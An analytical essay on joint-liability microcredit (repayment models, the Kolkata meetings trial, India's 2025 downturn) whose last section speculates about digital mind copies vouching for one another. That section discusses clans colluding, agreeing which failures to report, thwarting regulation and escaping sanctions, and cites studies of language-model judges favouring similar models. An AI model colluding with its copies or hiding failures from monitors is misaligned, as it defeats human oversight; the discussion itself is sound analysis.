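Suppose a season returns 300 six times in ten, 200 three times in ten and nothing one time in ten, and the lender needs 115 per loan as before. A woman can pay both loans after a season that returns 300, but only her own after one that returns 200. Suppose also that she values 100 next season as much as 65 today.

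| What losing the friendship would cost her (δS) | Loans repaid, individual liability | Loans repaid, joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 42 | 90% | 81% |
| 42 to 120 | 90% | 93% |
| More than 120 | 96% | 93% |

If the friendship is worth little, neither woman will cover for the other under either contract, and joint liability lowers repayment because nobody repays unless both succeed. Joint liability does better in the middle range, where the women cover for each other only if their own credit depends on it. If the friendship is worth more than 120, they cover for each other under either contract, and joint liability only adds defaults when one partner fails and the other has a middling season.

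Joint and individual liability do equally well if a successful borrower can always afford to repay both loans. If a middling season returned 250, close friends would repay 99 per cent of loans under either contract. Joint liability does worst where middling seasons are more common than good ones. If the chances of a middling and a good season were swapped, borrowers would repay at most 87 per cent of loans under joint liability, less than strangers would repay under individual liability.

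De Quidt and colleagues also simulated groups of five, using estimates of small-business profits in Sri Lanka and of lenders' costs. In their central case, joint-liability groups repaid 98 per cent of loans however strong their ties were. Without joint liability, groups repaid 91 per cent if a woman who refused to help would lose ties worth a tenth of her loan, and nearly all if those ties were worth half of it. Borrowers were about equally well off under the two contracts when the ties were worth about 30 per cent of the loan. They had no data on what real ties are worth, so they could not say which groups have ties that strong. Informal help has a further advantage if members' incomes rise and fall together, because in a bad season the lucky members cannot rescue everyone, and under joint liability they default too.

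The model could explain why dropping joint liability on Leyte seemed to hurt repayment mainly among women with few ties. Women with close ties may have kept helping one another, and without the group penalty some of them could repay their own loans even when their partners did not. But the Leyte evidence on ties was weak, and the trial did not record who covered for whom. De Quidt and colleagues also predict that lenders will use joint liability mostly where ties are moderately strong, but they know of no data that could test this.

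Not every close relationship can support such an agreement. Sisters may not be able to convincingly threaten to stop speaking to each other, which de Quidt and colleagues suggest is one reason lenders often keep relatives out of the same group. The agreement can also fail if a woman learns weeks before the meeting that her friend cannot pay. She may end the friendship while she can still gain something by doing so, and then refuse to help.

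### What weekly meetings did in Kolkata

Friends can cover for each other without attending group meetings, but meetings may make it easier, because they save the lender's time and so lower the repayment. Suppose a loan officer's trip costs 10 and his business with each borrower costs another 2, on top of the 115. Visiting two women separately costs 12 per loan, and meeting them together costs 7. If they cover for each other, the lender must charge 132 with separate visits and 127 with a joint meeting. Two women whose friendship is worth 130 to each would therefore cover for each other only if they met the loan officer together.

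Meetings may also create friendships. Feigenberg, Field and Pande (2013) tested this in *The Economic Returns to Social Interaction* with Village Financial Services, a lender in Kolkata, India. In 2006 it lent 4,000 rupees (about 100 dollars) under individual liability to each member of 100 new groups of about ten women. Most members were neighbours, but few described one another as friends. The researchers randomly assigned 30 groups to meet and repay weekly, 38 to meet and repay monthly, and 32 to meet weekly but repay monthly. After the first loan, all the groups moved to the same fortnightly schedule, so any later difference between them had to come from the first year.

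The table compares groups that met and repaid weekly with groups that did so monthly. The researchers measured the first three outcomes about 16 months after the first loan ended. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| | Monthly groups | Effect of meeting weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Times two members met in the past 30 days, outside repayment meetings | 5.5 | +2.0 (1.0) |
| Two members spent the main Bengali festival together | 15% | +7 points (4) |
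| Member gave a lottery ticket to another member | 28% | +7 points (3) |
| Second loan not fully repaid 44 weeks after it was due | 7.2% | −5.2 points (2.1) |

The lottery measured whether women expected to share risks. Each had one of 11 tickets in a draw for a shop voucher worth 200 rupees, and she could have the lender give extra tickets to members of her first group. Every ticket she gave lowered her own chance but raised the chance that somebody in the group would win, so a selfish woman would give one only if she expected winners to share. Weekly meetings increased giving by 9 points (5) when the prize came as four small vouchers and by 4 points (4) when it was a single voucher. The larger increase with small vouchers fits the idea that the women hoped for a share and were not just being generous, though the difference could be due to chance.

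About 28 of the 392 women in monthly groups defaulted, compared with 6 of the 306 in weekly groups, so the fall in default is large but rests on few cases. Paying weekly might also have taught women better financial habits, whether or not they made friends. The 32 groups that met weekly and repaid monthly were meant to settle this, but half of them met less often than the rules required because loan officers cancelled meetings at which they had no money to collect. Officers cancelled more often after heavy monsoon rain, so Feigenberg and colleagues used rainfall to estimate the meetings' effect. Meeting weekly cut default by an estimated 7.7 percentage points (3.8) even when women repaid monthly. This assumes that the early rain affected repayment a year or more later only through the meetings. When they left out groups with Muslim members, most of whom had been assigned to this arm by chance,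 the estimate was similar but no longer statistically significant.

The trial shows that meetings can reduce default without a guarantee. It does not show whether adding a guarantee would have reduced default further, because every woman was liable only for her own loan. It also cannot show whether the women lent each other money, monitored each other more closely or feared losing their new friends.

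Weekly meetings cost the lender about 85 rupees more per client in staff time and saved about 30 rupees in unpaid loans, so lower default alone did not cover their cost. It is also unclear whether borrowers gained. In the model by de Quidt and colleagues, women who would benefit from spending more time together arrange it themselves, so a lender that forces them to meet more often makes them worse off unless something else is keeping them apart. Custom may have kept women apart in Kolkata. When Feigenberg and colleagues interviewed 50 borrowers there about how they spent their days, 66 per cent wanted more friends to spend time with, and the researchers thought that customs keeping women at home were a bigger obstacle than lack of time. Repayment meetings gave the women an acceptable reason to go out.

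### Several reasons to repay

Group loans usually give a woman several reasons to repay, and she may need only some of them. Suppose she owes 125. If she defaults, she loses future loans worth 100 to her and faces embarrassment at the meeting and her partners' anger, each as bad for her as losing 40. She repays because these add up to 180. If the lender drops joint liability and her partners no longer mind, she still stands to lose 140, so she still repays. The same is true if the lender keeps joint liability but lets her repay in private. If the lender makes both changes, she stands to lose only 100, so she defaults. Two trials that each removed one of these pressures would therefore find no effect on repayment, even though removing both would lead her to default.

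The trials of joint liability fit this explanation, because the lenders kept or added other pressures. Green Bank still collected payments in public, and its officers spent more time on collection in new centres without joint liability. XacBank took collateral from most individual borrowers, and both lenders kept promising further loans. None of these trials compared public with private payment under the same contract, so the role of public payment remains a reasonable guess.

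The evidence for the dynamic incentive is better. It comes from the South African trial of cheaper next loans and from the Krishna crisis, where women close to a new loan were far more likely to repay than women who had just borrowed. But the women who had just borrowed also owed more, so the Krishna comparison does not isolate the effect of expecting a new loan.

In the model by de Quidt and colleagues, a borrower who gets no help from friends repays only if r ≤ δV, meaning that the future loans she would lose by defaulting are worth at least as much as the payment she would avoid. Otherwise, peer pressure cannot make borrowers repay, and they all default immediately. The model assumes that borrowers cannot save. A borrower who could save her instalments instead of paying them might eventually finance the business herself, and then losing credit would not worry her. It would also worry her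 less if another lender would lend to her.

### Why lenders gave up the guarantee

Grameen and the Bolivian lender BancoSol are the best-known lenders to move from joint liability towards individual lending. Grameen and other lenders that made the change kept their regular group meetings. ASA, another very large lender in Bangladesh, also grew by making individual loans and collecting them from groups. Bandhan, one of India's largest microlenders, had 3.6 million loans outstanding in 2011 and used no joint liability, but it made most of its loans through borrowing groups.

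Group lending without joint liability is hard to find in the statistics. The MIX Market, a database of microlenders around the world, classifies a loan as individual if the lender considers only the borrower, even if it pays out and collects the money through a group. A decline in joint liability therefore does not necessarily mean that lenders are doing less group lending.

Lenders' choices are also weak evidence about which contract gets loans repaid, because a lender may give up joint liability to charge more. Under joint liability a woman must sometimes pay two debts, and she will do so only if each is fairly small. If each woman in the table valued the friendship at 100, a charity that wanted only to cover its costs would choose joint liability, which raises repayment from 90 to 93 per cent. A monopoly lender seeking the most profit could charge up to 156 under individual liability before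 borrowers preferred to default, but only 140 under joint liability. It would collect an average of 140 per loan under individual liability and 130 under joint liability, so it would choose individual liability, even though fewer women would repay and the average borrower would keep 100 a season instead of 110.

This is the reasoning behind de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2018), *Commercialization and the decline of joint liability microcredit*. They found signs in the MIX Market data that joint liability was declining, and argued that this was because more lenders were seeking profits and more were competing for the same borrowers. Competition presumably matters because a borrower who can get loans elsewhere has less to lose by defaulting, and joint liability relies on the threat of losing future loans to make her repay her partner's loan as well as her own. The data supported their model's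 main predictions. But the lenders chose their own contracts, so other explanations remain possible. Profit-seeking lenders may serve better-off clients who want larger loans. As loans get larger, borrowers' friendships usually do not get stronger, so both formal and informal guarantees weaken.

### India's long downturn

India's recent troubles show how several of these supports can weaken together. Many Indian microlenders still lend to joint-liability groups. In March 2025, borrowers were behind on about 9.2 per cent of the money lent by specialist microlenders, up about 5 percentage points from a year earlier, according to *Micro Finance Institutions* (2025) by the credit-rating agency ICRA. ICRA blamed borrowers' heavy debts, social and political disruption, and high turnover among lenders' staff.

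According to Business Standard, the Microfinance Industry Network (MFIN), which the Reserve Bank of India recognises as the industry's self-regulator, reported that 4.1 per cent of the money lent was between 31 and 180 days overdue in September 2025, compared with 4.2 per cent a year earlier. Total lending had meanwhile fallen by 16.8 per cent (MFIN, 2025). By the end of December it had fallen another 7.3 per cent, to 3.15 trillion rupees, though MFIN (2026) also reported that credit quality had improved.

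Part of the improvement comes from how lenders count bad loans. The usual measure of arrears excludes debts more than 180 days late. In *MicroLend* (2026), the credit bureau CRIF High Mark also counts these debts, including written-off ones, for loans made in the previous three years.

| | March 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total lent (trillion rupees) | 3.81 | 3.21 | 3.31 |
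| 1 to 180 days overdue | 7.6% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| More than 180 days overdue or written off | 9.1% | 17.3% | 16.3% |

Many loans that had been a few months late in 2025 were evidently never repaid. The lower figure for older debts may overstate the damage, since some lenders keep reporting loans they have already written off. But Business Standard reports that the specialist lenders' provisions and write-offs also rose, from 4.4 per cent of lending in September 2023 to 15.5 per cent in September 2025.

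New loans seem to be performing better. SIDBI's *Microfinance Pulse* (2026), from a state development bank, reports that arrears of more than 30 days fell in each of the ten largest states in the year to June 2026, and that loans made in 2025 were being repaid better. Lenders had also become more selective. MFIN says that nearly five million clients had dropped out of formal finance by late 2025, so some of the improvement probably comes from the change in who can get a loan.

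Several changes probably weakened the group guarantee, though it is hard to tell how much each contributed. One was that women began borrowing from many lenders at once. In September 2024, a quarter of the specialist lenders' clients owed money to more than three lenders. ICRA reports that this share had fallen to about 14 per cent by June 2025, as the industry tightened its limits. A woman with four lenders loses less if one cuts her off, and her partners, who may owe the same lenders, are less able to cover her repayments.

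CRIF High Mark's figures imply that the average new loan also grew by 18 per cent, from about 52,000 rupees in early 2025 to about 61,500 a year later. A group member who would have covered the smaller sum to preserve a friendship may not cover the larger one.

Lenders have also complained that members skip meetings and pay by phone. Phone payment saves time, but members who stop meeting no longer see who has paid, and neighbours who might have become friends in weekly groups like Kolkata's may hardly know one another. Lenders then turned away more applicants, so borrowers were less confident of getting another loan. That weakened the incentive to repay on which the other pressures depend.

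Joint liability did not protect Indian lenders in the downturn, when these other supports failed. It is unclear whether they would have lost less without it, because over-indebted women might have defaulted under any contract and the published arrears do not separate joint-liability loans from individual ones.

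## Would copies that vouch for one another choose and discipline well?

Indian group lending weakened as women borrowed from more lenders and met one another less. Borrowers who were copies of one another would start out knowing one another extremely well. Copies are digital minds (minds that run as software) duplicated from the same original, and they may later diverge. New copies share every memory, habit and skill, but after a year in different jobs they share only a past, much as grown human siblings do. Two copies of one original are called siblings, and all of an original's copies together form its clan, the economist Robin Hanson's word for them.

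Nobody has lent money to a group of copies, so any conclusion about them from theories of joint liability is an inference. Its reliability depends on how closely copies resemble the borrowers those theories describe.

### Proposals for copies that answer for one another

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discusses emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Part of their advantage would be trust, because an employer could learn how loyal copies of one saved mind are by testing them exhaustively, including in staged situations, and inspecting their software. Their values might still drift as their experiences differed, so members would agree to be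 deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies from the same saved state. Shulman thought such copies could cooperate even without laws.

Hanson was doubtful. His reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, argues that the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions and that their values may drift apart as a result, which could be expensive to detect and correct. He thought minds with shared values coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much", and that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. In another post, he accepted that copy clans would have even stronger reasons to cooperate than families do. He expected firms and cities to respond by watching for nepotism and avoiding heavy reliance on any one clan.

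Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, come closest to proposing joint liability. They point out that people answer for what they did years ago, and that two instances of an AI may be more alike than one person at two distant stages of life. Related instances may therefore share rights and responsibilities, for example over a common reputation. A comment on Overcoming Bias quotes a similar idea, apparently from Hanson, that a clan "would make sense as a unit of reputation and governance". Both ideas concern who could fairly answer for whom, and leave open whether joint liability would make copies choose partners well or behave more carefully.

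A lender would also have to know which borrowers were copies of which original. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that the law will have to identify AI agents and tell them apart before it can deter harm or hold anyone accountable for what they do. It also predicts that AIs will share control only with others that share their goals, which resembles the sorting in Ghatak's model of peer selection.

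### What is left to choose among copies

In Ghatak's model, a borrower's choice of partner is informative because potential partners differ and their neighbours know how. Fresh copies of one original all have the same chance of success, so any copy is as good a partner as any other, and when one copy vouches for another, the lender learns no more than if it had vouched for itself.

The lender may still not know whether a clan is safe or risky. Suppose that every copy in one clan succeeds 90 per cent of the time, like the safe borrowers in the running example, and every copy in another succeeds only 50 per cent of the time. If copies from the same clan guarantee one another, every pair is either two safe copies or two risky ones. Ghatak predicted this sorting, but Thai villages achieved it only weakly. The safe clan then gets its discount even though no copy chose its partner.

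But the discount depends on siblings failing at different times. If the outcome correlation ρ is 0.8, liability payments come due only a fifth as often as when outcomes are independent. With a liability payment of 50, the gap between what successful safe and risky copies expect to pay shrinks from 20 to 4. Under the best single contract that covers the lender's costs, the safe clan's gain from joint liability falls from about 6 per borrower to about 1.

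A lender could also test a clan directly, which a village bank can't do because a borrower can't live through the same season ten times. It could give ten copies a trial version of the work and lend to the clan only if at least eight succeeded. If the trials are independent, that rule accepts 93 per cent of safe clans and about 5 per cent of risky ones. But a single bad month could spoil all ten trials, and copies that recognised the trial might behave better than they would with real money. The lender may also need the trial copies' consent, since Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it.

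Vouching adds little when lenders can test this cheaply. In the South African referral trial, the lender already had credit records and proof of employment, and letting borrowers pick out reliable friends had no detectable benefit. A lender that could test the original would know even more.

Copies that have diverged are more promising. One may have learned to trade fruit, another to keep accounts, and a third may have picked up careless habits. Their chances of success now differ, so it matters which partners a copy chooses. A copy might know more than the lender about how a mind like its own goes wrong under pressure, but it might also be a biased judge.

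The nearest evidence comes from language models, because developers run many copies of one trained model. It is unsettled whether such models are minds, and the ones in these studies are several generations old. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models compare summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people. OpenAI's GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. The researchers then trained models to recognise their own writing, and the better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own writing.

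A copy might approve of a sibling's plan because it would have made the same plan, not out of loyalty. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models overrate text they find predictable, whether or not they wrote it. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

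Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a clan's diverged copies are now safe and half risky. A discerning voucher that recommends 90 per cent of the safe ones and 20 per cent of the risky ones gives the lender a pool that is 82 per cent safe. Without joint liability, the lender could charge that pool 139 instead of the single price of 164. A voucher that finds its siblings' plans familiar might recommend 95 per cent of the safe copies and 70 per cent of the risky ones, and the price would fall only to about 157.

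Making a copy liable for the sibling it vouches for would not necessarily correct its misjudgments. Payments for accuracy improved Indian business owners' rankings of their neighbours because the owners knew more than they had been reporting. A copy that sincerely misjudges its sibling has no better answer to report. The prospect of a loss might make it examine the sibling more carefully, but it would still rely on the same faculties that led to the misjudgment.

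Copies would also have a bad reason to prefer siblings as partners, since a copy avoids the liability payment when it and its partner fail together. With ρ at 0.8 between siblings and zero between strangers, pairing with a sibling instead of an equally reliable stranger saves a safe copy 3.60 on average and a risky copy 10. The lender loses whatever the copies save. If copies chose their own partners, they would probably form the groups whose guarantees are worth least.

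### When one copy succeeds and its sibling fails

A liability payment changes behaviour only if one partner can sometimes pay for the other. Partners who choose their projects together choose safe ones up to a limit of 145, but that limit is based on the assumption that their projects are independent.

Now suppose that two copies always choose the same project and that their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, whichever project they choose. With a liability payment of 50, each keeps on average

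0.9 × (200 − r) − 4.5 × (1 − ρ) from the safe project, and

0.5 × (260 − r) − 12.5 × (1 − ρ) from the risky one.

The copies do better with the safe project when 0.4r is less than 50 + 8(1 − ρ), so the repayment r must stay below 125 + 20(1 − ρ). The lender needs 115 on average and collects 0.9r + 4.5(1 − ρ) from each copy that runs the safe project, so it must charge 127.8 − 5(1 − ρ). The loan is viable as long as this charge is below the copies' limit, which requires 25(1 − ρ) to be at least 2.8, or ρ to be at most about 0.89.

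| Outcome correlation (ρ) | Repayment the lender needs | Highest repayment at which copies stay safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122.8 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 125.3 | 135 |
| 0.8 | 126.8 | 129 |
| 0.89 | 127.2 | 127.2 |
| 1 | 127.8 | 125 |

The limit of 0.89 is generous only because the individual loan in the running example falls just 2.8 short of working. A more tempting gamble would lower the limit.

Raising the liability payment doesn't help much either. To keep both copies safe, the payment multiplied by (1 − ρ) must be at least 5.6, so at a ρ of 0.95 the payment would have to be 111. But a safe copy that owes 127 on its own loan has only 73 left out of its 200, and a payment of 73 raises the limit on ρ only from 0.89 to about 0.92.

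How correlated copies' outcomes would be depends largely on the work they do. According to another line quoted in the comments on Overcoming Bias, a few clans would dominate each occupation. If so, copies in the same clan would sell the same service in the same market, and a fall in its price would lower all their incomes. Shulman expects employers to save a mind at its most productive moment and run copies from that state, so the copies would share its oversights as well as its skills.

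Theft could also hurt a whole clan. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a clan may earn its income from the knowledge its copies hold, and that one act of piracy could destroy the value of that knowledge. They also warn that an attacker with an exact copy could experiment on it until an attack worked, then use that attack against all the other copies.

Such a rare shock could do great damage while barely affecting the measured correlation. Suppose each copy fails in one season out of ten, and an attack ruins the entire clan in one season out of 50. In other seasons the copies fail independently. Then ρ is only about 0.18, and a pair of siblings looks like a sound group. But the chance that all five members of a group fail together is one in 50, compared with one in 100,000 if failures were fully independent. A lender that followed the clan for 30 seasons would more likely than not see no attack.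 Lending to many groups from the same clan would not protect the lender, because they would all default in the same season.

High correlation also removes most of the saving on inspections. At a ρ of 0.89, a bank would have to consider checking nine pairs of safe copies in a hundred instead of one, almost the same rate as for individual loans.

### Deciding alike

Partners who can secretly switch projects gain nothing from Stiglitz's contract, because each is tempted to gamble while the other plays safe. Copies might seem able to avoid this problem, since a copy tempted to gamble can infer that its sibling is tempted too. The table shows what a copy keeps on average when the repayment is 122.8, the liability payment is 50, and outcomes are independent.

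| | Sibling runs the safe project | Sibling gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Copy runs the safe project | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| Copy gambles | 66.1 | 56.1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A copy keeps more if it gambles, whatever its sibling does, but both keep more if neither gambles than if both do. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), by the philosopher David Lewis, considers two prisoners who think so much alike that each one's choice is good evidence of the other's.

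Philosophers disagree about what a prisoner in that position should do. On one view, a copy should consider only what its own choice causes. Its choice doesn't affect its sibling's, so it should gamble. Its sibling will reason the same way, and both will end up with 56.1. On the other view, a copy should treat its choice as deciding for both, so it compares 65.0 with 56.1 and runs the safe project. Being identical is therefore not enough to keep copies from cheating one another.

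Copies that reason in the second way can differ a little and still choose the safe project. In this example, it remains the better choice as long as a copy expects its sibling to match its choice at least 68 per cent of the time. The lender would therefore want siblings that still think alike but whose businesses no longer fail together. As the copies' experiences diverge, however, both similarities may well weaken, and nobody knows which would fade faster.

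Thinking alike would also change who does the watching. In the earlier group of five villagers, nobody watched, because watching cost 10 and saved each of the others only 5. Copies who treat their choice as common to all of them would each spend 10 to save 5 if they all watched, so they need a way to act differently from one another. If each received a number when it was created, they could take turns in order, and each would pay 2.50 on average to save 5. Villagers can take turns too, but they have more reason to shirk when their turn comes.

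Copies might find it very easy to monitor one another. A copy knows which excuses it would make and where it would hide money, and it might be able to read another copy's records as easily as its own.

This familiarity does not help a copy catch a mistake it would also have made. Suppose each copy wrongly approves one in five unsound projects. If the copies' mistakes were independent, review by a second copy would reduce the share approved to 4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.6 between their mistakes, the share would be about 14 per cent. Adding more reviewers would help little if all the copies shared most of the remaining errors.

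Language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers would match by chance a third of the time. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same design, but the larger and more accurate ones made highly similar mistakes even when their companies and designs differed. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

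Copies of a single model might share more errors than these different models did. But the tests asked every model exactly the same question, whereas copies that had worked in different places would bring different information to a decision. One of them might know that the fruit market had closed. The studies are therefore better evidence about errors of reasoning than about errors of fact.

### What a copy could lose

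Peer enforcement works on villagers because a woman who lets her group down still has to live among its members. A copy might have even more to lose. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), reports that Hanson expects most of an emulation's companions to come from its own clan or from other established clans it works with. A copy whose siblings refused to recommend it, share what they had learned or work beside it could lose both its livelihood and its companions.

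A copy would also have ways to escape peer pressure that a villager lacks. A reader objected on Overcoming Bias that a clan's agreement to hold out for higher wages could collapse as soon as one member accepted less and let others copy it, because that member would found a new clan. By the same reasoning, a copy shunned by its siblings for refusing to repay could surround itself with copies that did not mind.

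Short-lived copies are harder still to punish. Hanson expects emulations to make "spurs", copies that exist for a few hours to finish one task and then end. Because a spur will never apply for another loan, the threat of refusing one can deter it only if it cares what happens to the clan.

Shulman thinks many copies would accept being replaced. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He concedes that the question was about a person's successors, not siblings copied from the same original. Willingness to be replaced could hurt a lender as well as help. Bostrom and Shulman observe that a group whose members would sacrifice themselves for a common goal undermines any legal system that relies on the fear of personal punishment. Sanctions might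 have to target the group's goals or whoever created its members.

For a lender, this means refusing credit to the whole clan. If it bars only the copy that defaulted, a sibling with a clean record can apply the next day. But if it bars every copy for one default, the others lose their reason to repay, as Hindu women in Kolar did when their partners stopped paying. A penalty that grows with the share of the clan's debt left unpaid would avoid both problems, if the lender could recognise the clan's members.

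Sibling copies may also be reluctant to punish one another. De Quidt and colleagues suggested that sisters cannot convincingly threaten to stop speaking, and a copy that values its sibling's interests as its own would hurt itself by hurting the sibling. In the earlier example, two villagers owed 80 each, and losing credit would cost one of them 50 and the other 100. The second could threaten the first into paying. Copies with shared aims would instead compare their combined costs, 150 for defaulting and 160 for repaying, and default without the bribe that villagers had to negotiate.

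Collusion would extend beyond repayment. Bostrom and Shulman expect that better coordination within small groups could help companies form cartels and thwart regulation by the wider society. *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, warns that clans may be better than today's families at forming coalitions, and that legal systems may need stronger safeguards to keep clans from influencing their decisions. A clan that guaranteed its members' loans could agree on which failures to report, and outsiders would find it hard to turn one member against the rest.

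### The case for copies as guarantors

Much of what goes wrong in real groups comes from mistrust. For example, two women who could both pay may default because neither expects the other to pay. Copies that knew their own behavior would be less likely to make this mistake. They might also be willing to pool everything they had, which real groups rarely do.

In the earlier example of uneven harvests, each partner owes 0.09 and will give up at most 45 per cent of its output. If the two pool their output, they will repay both loans as long as the total is at least 0.4.

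| Share of loans repaid | Independent outputs | Identical outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual liability | 80% | 80% |
| Joint liability, partners who trust one another | 88% | 80% |
| Joint liability, partners who also pool | 92% | 80% |

Shared aims could also reduce the waste of punishing borrowers who had nothing to pay with. In the example based on Rai and Sjostrom, plain joint liability required a threat of 160 against each woman, because she might have to pay two debts of 80. Siblings who count one another's losses as their own would pay 160 to avoid two losses of 80, so a threat of 80 against each would be enough. The average loss from undeserved punishment would fall from 1.60 per borrower to 0.80. Rai and Sjostrom achieved the same result by having partners report on each other, but here no copy would have to accuse its sibling. With a ρ of 0.8, the average loss would be about 6.60,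 not far below the 8 that borrowers lose under individual liability.

A large clan that pooled its returns could pose almost no risk to the lender. Suppose 1,000 copies borrow, each with the safe project, and fail independently. About 900 will succeed. The clan could pay the 115 per loan that the lender needs if at least 575 succeed, which is practically certain. The lender could then charge 115 instead of 127.8. It also wouldn't have to worry about gambling, because the clan would pay for its own failures and so keep an average of 65 per copy from safe projects but only 15 from risky ones.

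But copies that answer for one another are exposed to one another's losses. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that investors do better to own two separate companies than one merged company, because bankruptcy stops losses in one from reaching the other. Copies that borrow separately have the same protection, and the clan should give it up only if the lender cuts the repayment in return, which Green Bank did not do for its groups. In the season when an attack strikes all 1,000 copies, the lender loses everything, whatever the clan has promised.

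Another advantage of copies is that they can make agreements before they exist as separate minds. Hanson notes in his reply to Shulman that emulations could accept the terms of their lives before they were created. An original could therefore promise that whichever of its copies prospered would cover those that did not. The lender's guarantee clause would add nothing for copies or villagers who could bind themselves to such promises in advance.

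The promise might not last without enforcement. A copy that helps its sibling remembers the expense but not the benefit, so it may gradually become less willing to help, even if both would have endorsed the arrangement at the start. Shulman expects originals to guard against this. An original that cares equally about two future copies will want them to care equally about each other, and it could use training to strengthen that concern before they part. The lender would have to judge, perhaps years later, how well the training had worked.

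### Mixing clans, asking witnesses and sending auditors

The simplest remedy for correlated failure is to have copies guarantee members of other clans. With ρ at 0.8 between siblings, a lender needs a repayment of 126.8 from a pair of safe siblings but only 122.8 from two equally safe strangers whose projects are independent. The lender could charge the mixed pair the lower amount, which would leave them no worse off on average.

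Thai lenders could encourage variety in occupations but could not see the other risks members shared. Clan membership might be easier to check if a reliable register of copies existed. Mixing clans would still leave some shared risks, because the work on language models suggests that even separately built minds can go wrong in the same way.

Mixed pairs would also lose the benefit of deciding alike. They would have to watch each other, as villagers do, and a stranger's work may be harder to follow. A lender might do better to pair copies that work in different trades. Their judgement would still be alike, whether good or bad, but if one copy's market fell, the other could still pay.

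Shulman describes a more elaborate kind of mixing for countries that distrust each other. Teams of copies from each country's ruling clan would inspect both countries together, and every member would have its own means of raising a public alarm. Messages would be short and public to prevent codes, and the inspectors would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state so that they could not carry secrets home. A lender could similarly have a borrower's sibling and a member of a rival clan examine the borrower's accounts together, because the sibling would know where to look and the rival would have no reason to keep quiet. The arrangement would fail if the two clans profited from covering for each other, which they might if both were borrowers.

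Reports that come only from other copies would be less useful. Under Rai and Sjostrom's scheme, a villager has no reason to lie about her partner, but a copy that cared even slightly about another would have a reason to stay silent. Paying for favourable reports would work no better, because copies with shared aims could easily collude, and collusion defeats such payments.

Lenders to digital minds could gather evidence that village lenders cannot. *Rules* suggests using an archived copy of a mind, saved just before a key event, to work out what it knew and intended at the time. A lender that suspected a borrower of gambling on a risky project could give the archived copy the same choice many times and see how often it took that project. The archived copy could not coordinate its account with the other copies, because it would not know what had happened since. It is a separate question whether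 anyone should be allowed to run a mind repeatedly to gather evidence against it, and the consent that Bostrom and Shulman require for work would presumably apply here.

Outside audits could also become cheap. *Rules* describes an isolated police copy that examines private data in detail and then ends, revealing only whether it found a violation. Bostrom and Shulman add that the inspector's code could be public, so that everyone could verify how it works. Under individual liability with a repayment of 127.8, a borrower in the running example gains only 1.1 by gambling. If being caught meant losing future credit worth 100, checking one loan in 90 would deter it. The required rate rises with the gain from gambling, to about one loan in six if the repayment were 164. If audits deter gambling, joint liability adds little, because the safe borrower keeps 65 under either contract.

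Some copies may refuse such inspections because they sell their knowledge and fear that an auditor would leak it. Another copy that already has the same knowledge could inspect everything without learning a secret. In that case, a lender might reasonably rely on copies to watch one another for dishonesty and use outsiders to check their plans.
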